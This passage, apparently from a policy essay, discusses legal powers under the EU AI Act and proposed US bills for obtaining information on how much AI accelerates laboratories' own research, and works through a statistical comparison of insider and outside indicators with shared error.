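The EU AI Act gives officials broader powers. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can extend to source code. These powers could provide scores that no laboratory had selected. But they apply to models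 that a company places on the EU market, and the act's recitals exclude at least some purely internal use. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own research could therefore be out of reach, and the act doesn't specifically require laboratories to report how much AI speeds up that research.

US federal law has a similar gap. Fist, Khan and colleagues find in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of the information relevant to automated research. Two bills introduced in the summer of 2026 would change this a little. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act is more relevant because it would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research.

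OpenAI says laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. Fist and colleagues want companies to share such trends voluntarily, and would limit government mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. thezvi supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.

A legal requirement to disclose data mainly removes the laboratory's choice of what to publish. It might have revealed the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report much sooner. It wouldn't correct a leaky benchmark or overly enthusiastic survey answers, because the laboratory's own staff and software would still produce the numbers. Data that officials obtain by law therefore still belong in the laboratory's group, unless officials or their experts do the measuring.

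### When a good insider source is better

One objection to favouring outside indicators is that outsiders see less, so a precise source inside a laboratory can be more useful than several vague ones outside it. If an inside source has an error of 0.3 and each outside source has an independent error of 0.6, it takes the average of four outside sources to match the inside one. Outside sources also often share errors, for example because they all test public models. If the correlation between their errors is above 0.25, no number of them can match the inside source.

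The objection is therefore right for someone who is starting with nothing. For someone who already has five indicators from a laboratory, it matters more whether the new source repeats their shared error:

| Added to the five laboratory indicators | Standard deviation of the best combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 |
| Five more of the same kind | 0.41 |
| A perfectly precise laboratory indicator that still contains the shared error | 0.40 |
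| One outside indicator with an error of 1.2 | 0.40 |
| One outside indicator with an error of 0.6 | 0.35 |
| A review that removes a tenth of the shared error | 0.40 |
| A review that removes half of the shared error | 0.28 |

The calculation gives each review a separate error of 0.2. A laboratory indicator with no noise has a total error of 0.4, so it is more accurate alone than an outside indicator with an error of 0.6. But it improves the dashboard less, because the other five indicators can't cancel the shared error.

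A review with deep access can do better than either. It has to remove about 30% of the shared error to match the outside indicator with an error of 0.6, and it is clearly better if it removes half. So the objection holds for evaluators who can choose their own samples and rerun the tests, but not for another staff poll, however many people answer it. METR's assessment at Anthropic is somewhere in between, but nobody can say exactly where without knowing the size of the shared error.

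The objection also holds when analysts trust an outside indicator too much. Suppose an analyst believes the outside indicator's error is 0.6 and gives it a third of the weight, but its true error is 1.2. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.49, which is worse than if the analyst had ignored the outside indicator. At that weight, the indicator makes the estimate worse whenever its true error is above about 0.95. This is a danger with small studies such as the shadow evaluations, where two more questions could change the result. An analyst who is unsure of an outside indicator's error should therefore give it less weight, but should rarely ignore it.

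An outside indicator adds less once a good review is available. If a review had already removed half of the shared error, including the outside indicator with an error of 0.6 would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.28 to 0.26. Outside indicators are most useful for laboratories that don't let reviewers in.
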